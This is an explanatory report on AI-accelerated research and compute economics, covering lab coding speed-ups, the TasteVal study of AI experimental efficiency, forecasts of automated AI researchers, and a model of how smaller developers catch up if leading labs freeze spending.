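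*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. More efficient AI does more of the tasks it can already do, but the tasks that need people then delay the rest. Only more capable AI reduces the number of tasks that need people. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November test in which six models, including the two strongest, tried some of the organization's real work tasks, and none met its standard for an employee.

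Coding output has risen more clearly than research output. Epoch AI reports that on about 8% of working days, contributors to OpenAI's Codex software added code that would have taken very high effort, up from about 2% a year earlier. But in October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed an unusually good result from one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organizational investment.

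But a month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements could be true. AI may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, or its contribution may have grown since the period the October report covers. DeepMind's compute was not fixed in either case, so neither statement is evidence of what AI could do without more compute.

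*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how much AI-run research could achieve with fixed compute. Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every participant. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, Claude used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently. If that held for all of a lab's experiments, it would be worth about two and a half years of hardware progress at 1.4× a year.

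This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate it would grow 16× a year, far more than enough to offset a freeze in spending. But choosing better experiments can't save compute indefinitely, because answering some questions requires training a large model. Eight tasks also can't show whether the advantage holds near the frontier, where Whitfill and Wu's two estimates diverge.

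The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. But, as Tadepalli pointed out about Anthropic, a lab whose experimental compute is growing would speed up anyway. If the forecast is right, these AI researchers will arrive before spending is likely to level off, and labs will find out how much they can do with the chips they have.

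### Who catches up if the leaders level off?

A freeze in the leaders' spending would help smaller developers most on tasks where, past some point, a better AI is no more useful. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leader whose spending rises exponentially with a developer on a small fixed budget, both of whom benefit from cheaper hardware and better methods. It proves that the gap between them eventually disappears on any measure with an upper bound, such as a test score. If the measure has no upper bound, the gap disappears only if performance grows even more slowly than log log C, an extremely slow rate, where C is compute.

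They illustrate this with two software engineers. One checks an AI's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes. The AI's success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually do nearly as well as an expensive one. The other engineer wants the AI to complete the longest task possible, so the larger model will continue to be better for that work.

If the leader's spending also stops rising, its advantage in effective compute stays the same instead of growing. Suppose the leader has 90 times as much effective compute as the smaller developer, which is about the increase Fogelson and colleagues estimate is needed to halve a model's error rate. Suppose also that effective compute grows 4.2× a year for both, from 1.4× for hardware and 3× for methods. For task length, the example uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of how time horizons grow with training compute.

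| | Leader now | Smaller developer now | Leader in three years | Smaller developer in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on a fixed test | 10% | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Longest task | 77 hours | 10 hours | about 600 hours | 77 hours |

The smaller developer stays about three years behind the leader on both measures. The gap in error rate halves, while the gap in task length grows from 67 hours to over 500. The smaller developer would catch up only by spending more. A company that started with a tenth of the leader's budget and doubled its spending every year would match the leader in a little over three years if the leader's budget stayed the same.

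The example assumes that both developers get the same methods. In recent years the best open-weight models have trailed the leading models by a few months to a year, much less than three years, partly because their developers can copy published ideas and train on the leading models' outputs. Leading developers could make this harder by keeping their best models for internal research. Methods that improve results only at large scale would also help the leader more.

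Governments have most reason to care about other developers catching up with the leaders when a capability becomes dangerous at a fixed level, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Once the leaders reach that level, better methods keep lowering the cost for everyone else. If the leaders froze their spending, that could delay the first model to reach the dangerous level, but the number of developers able to build one would still grow every year.
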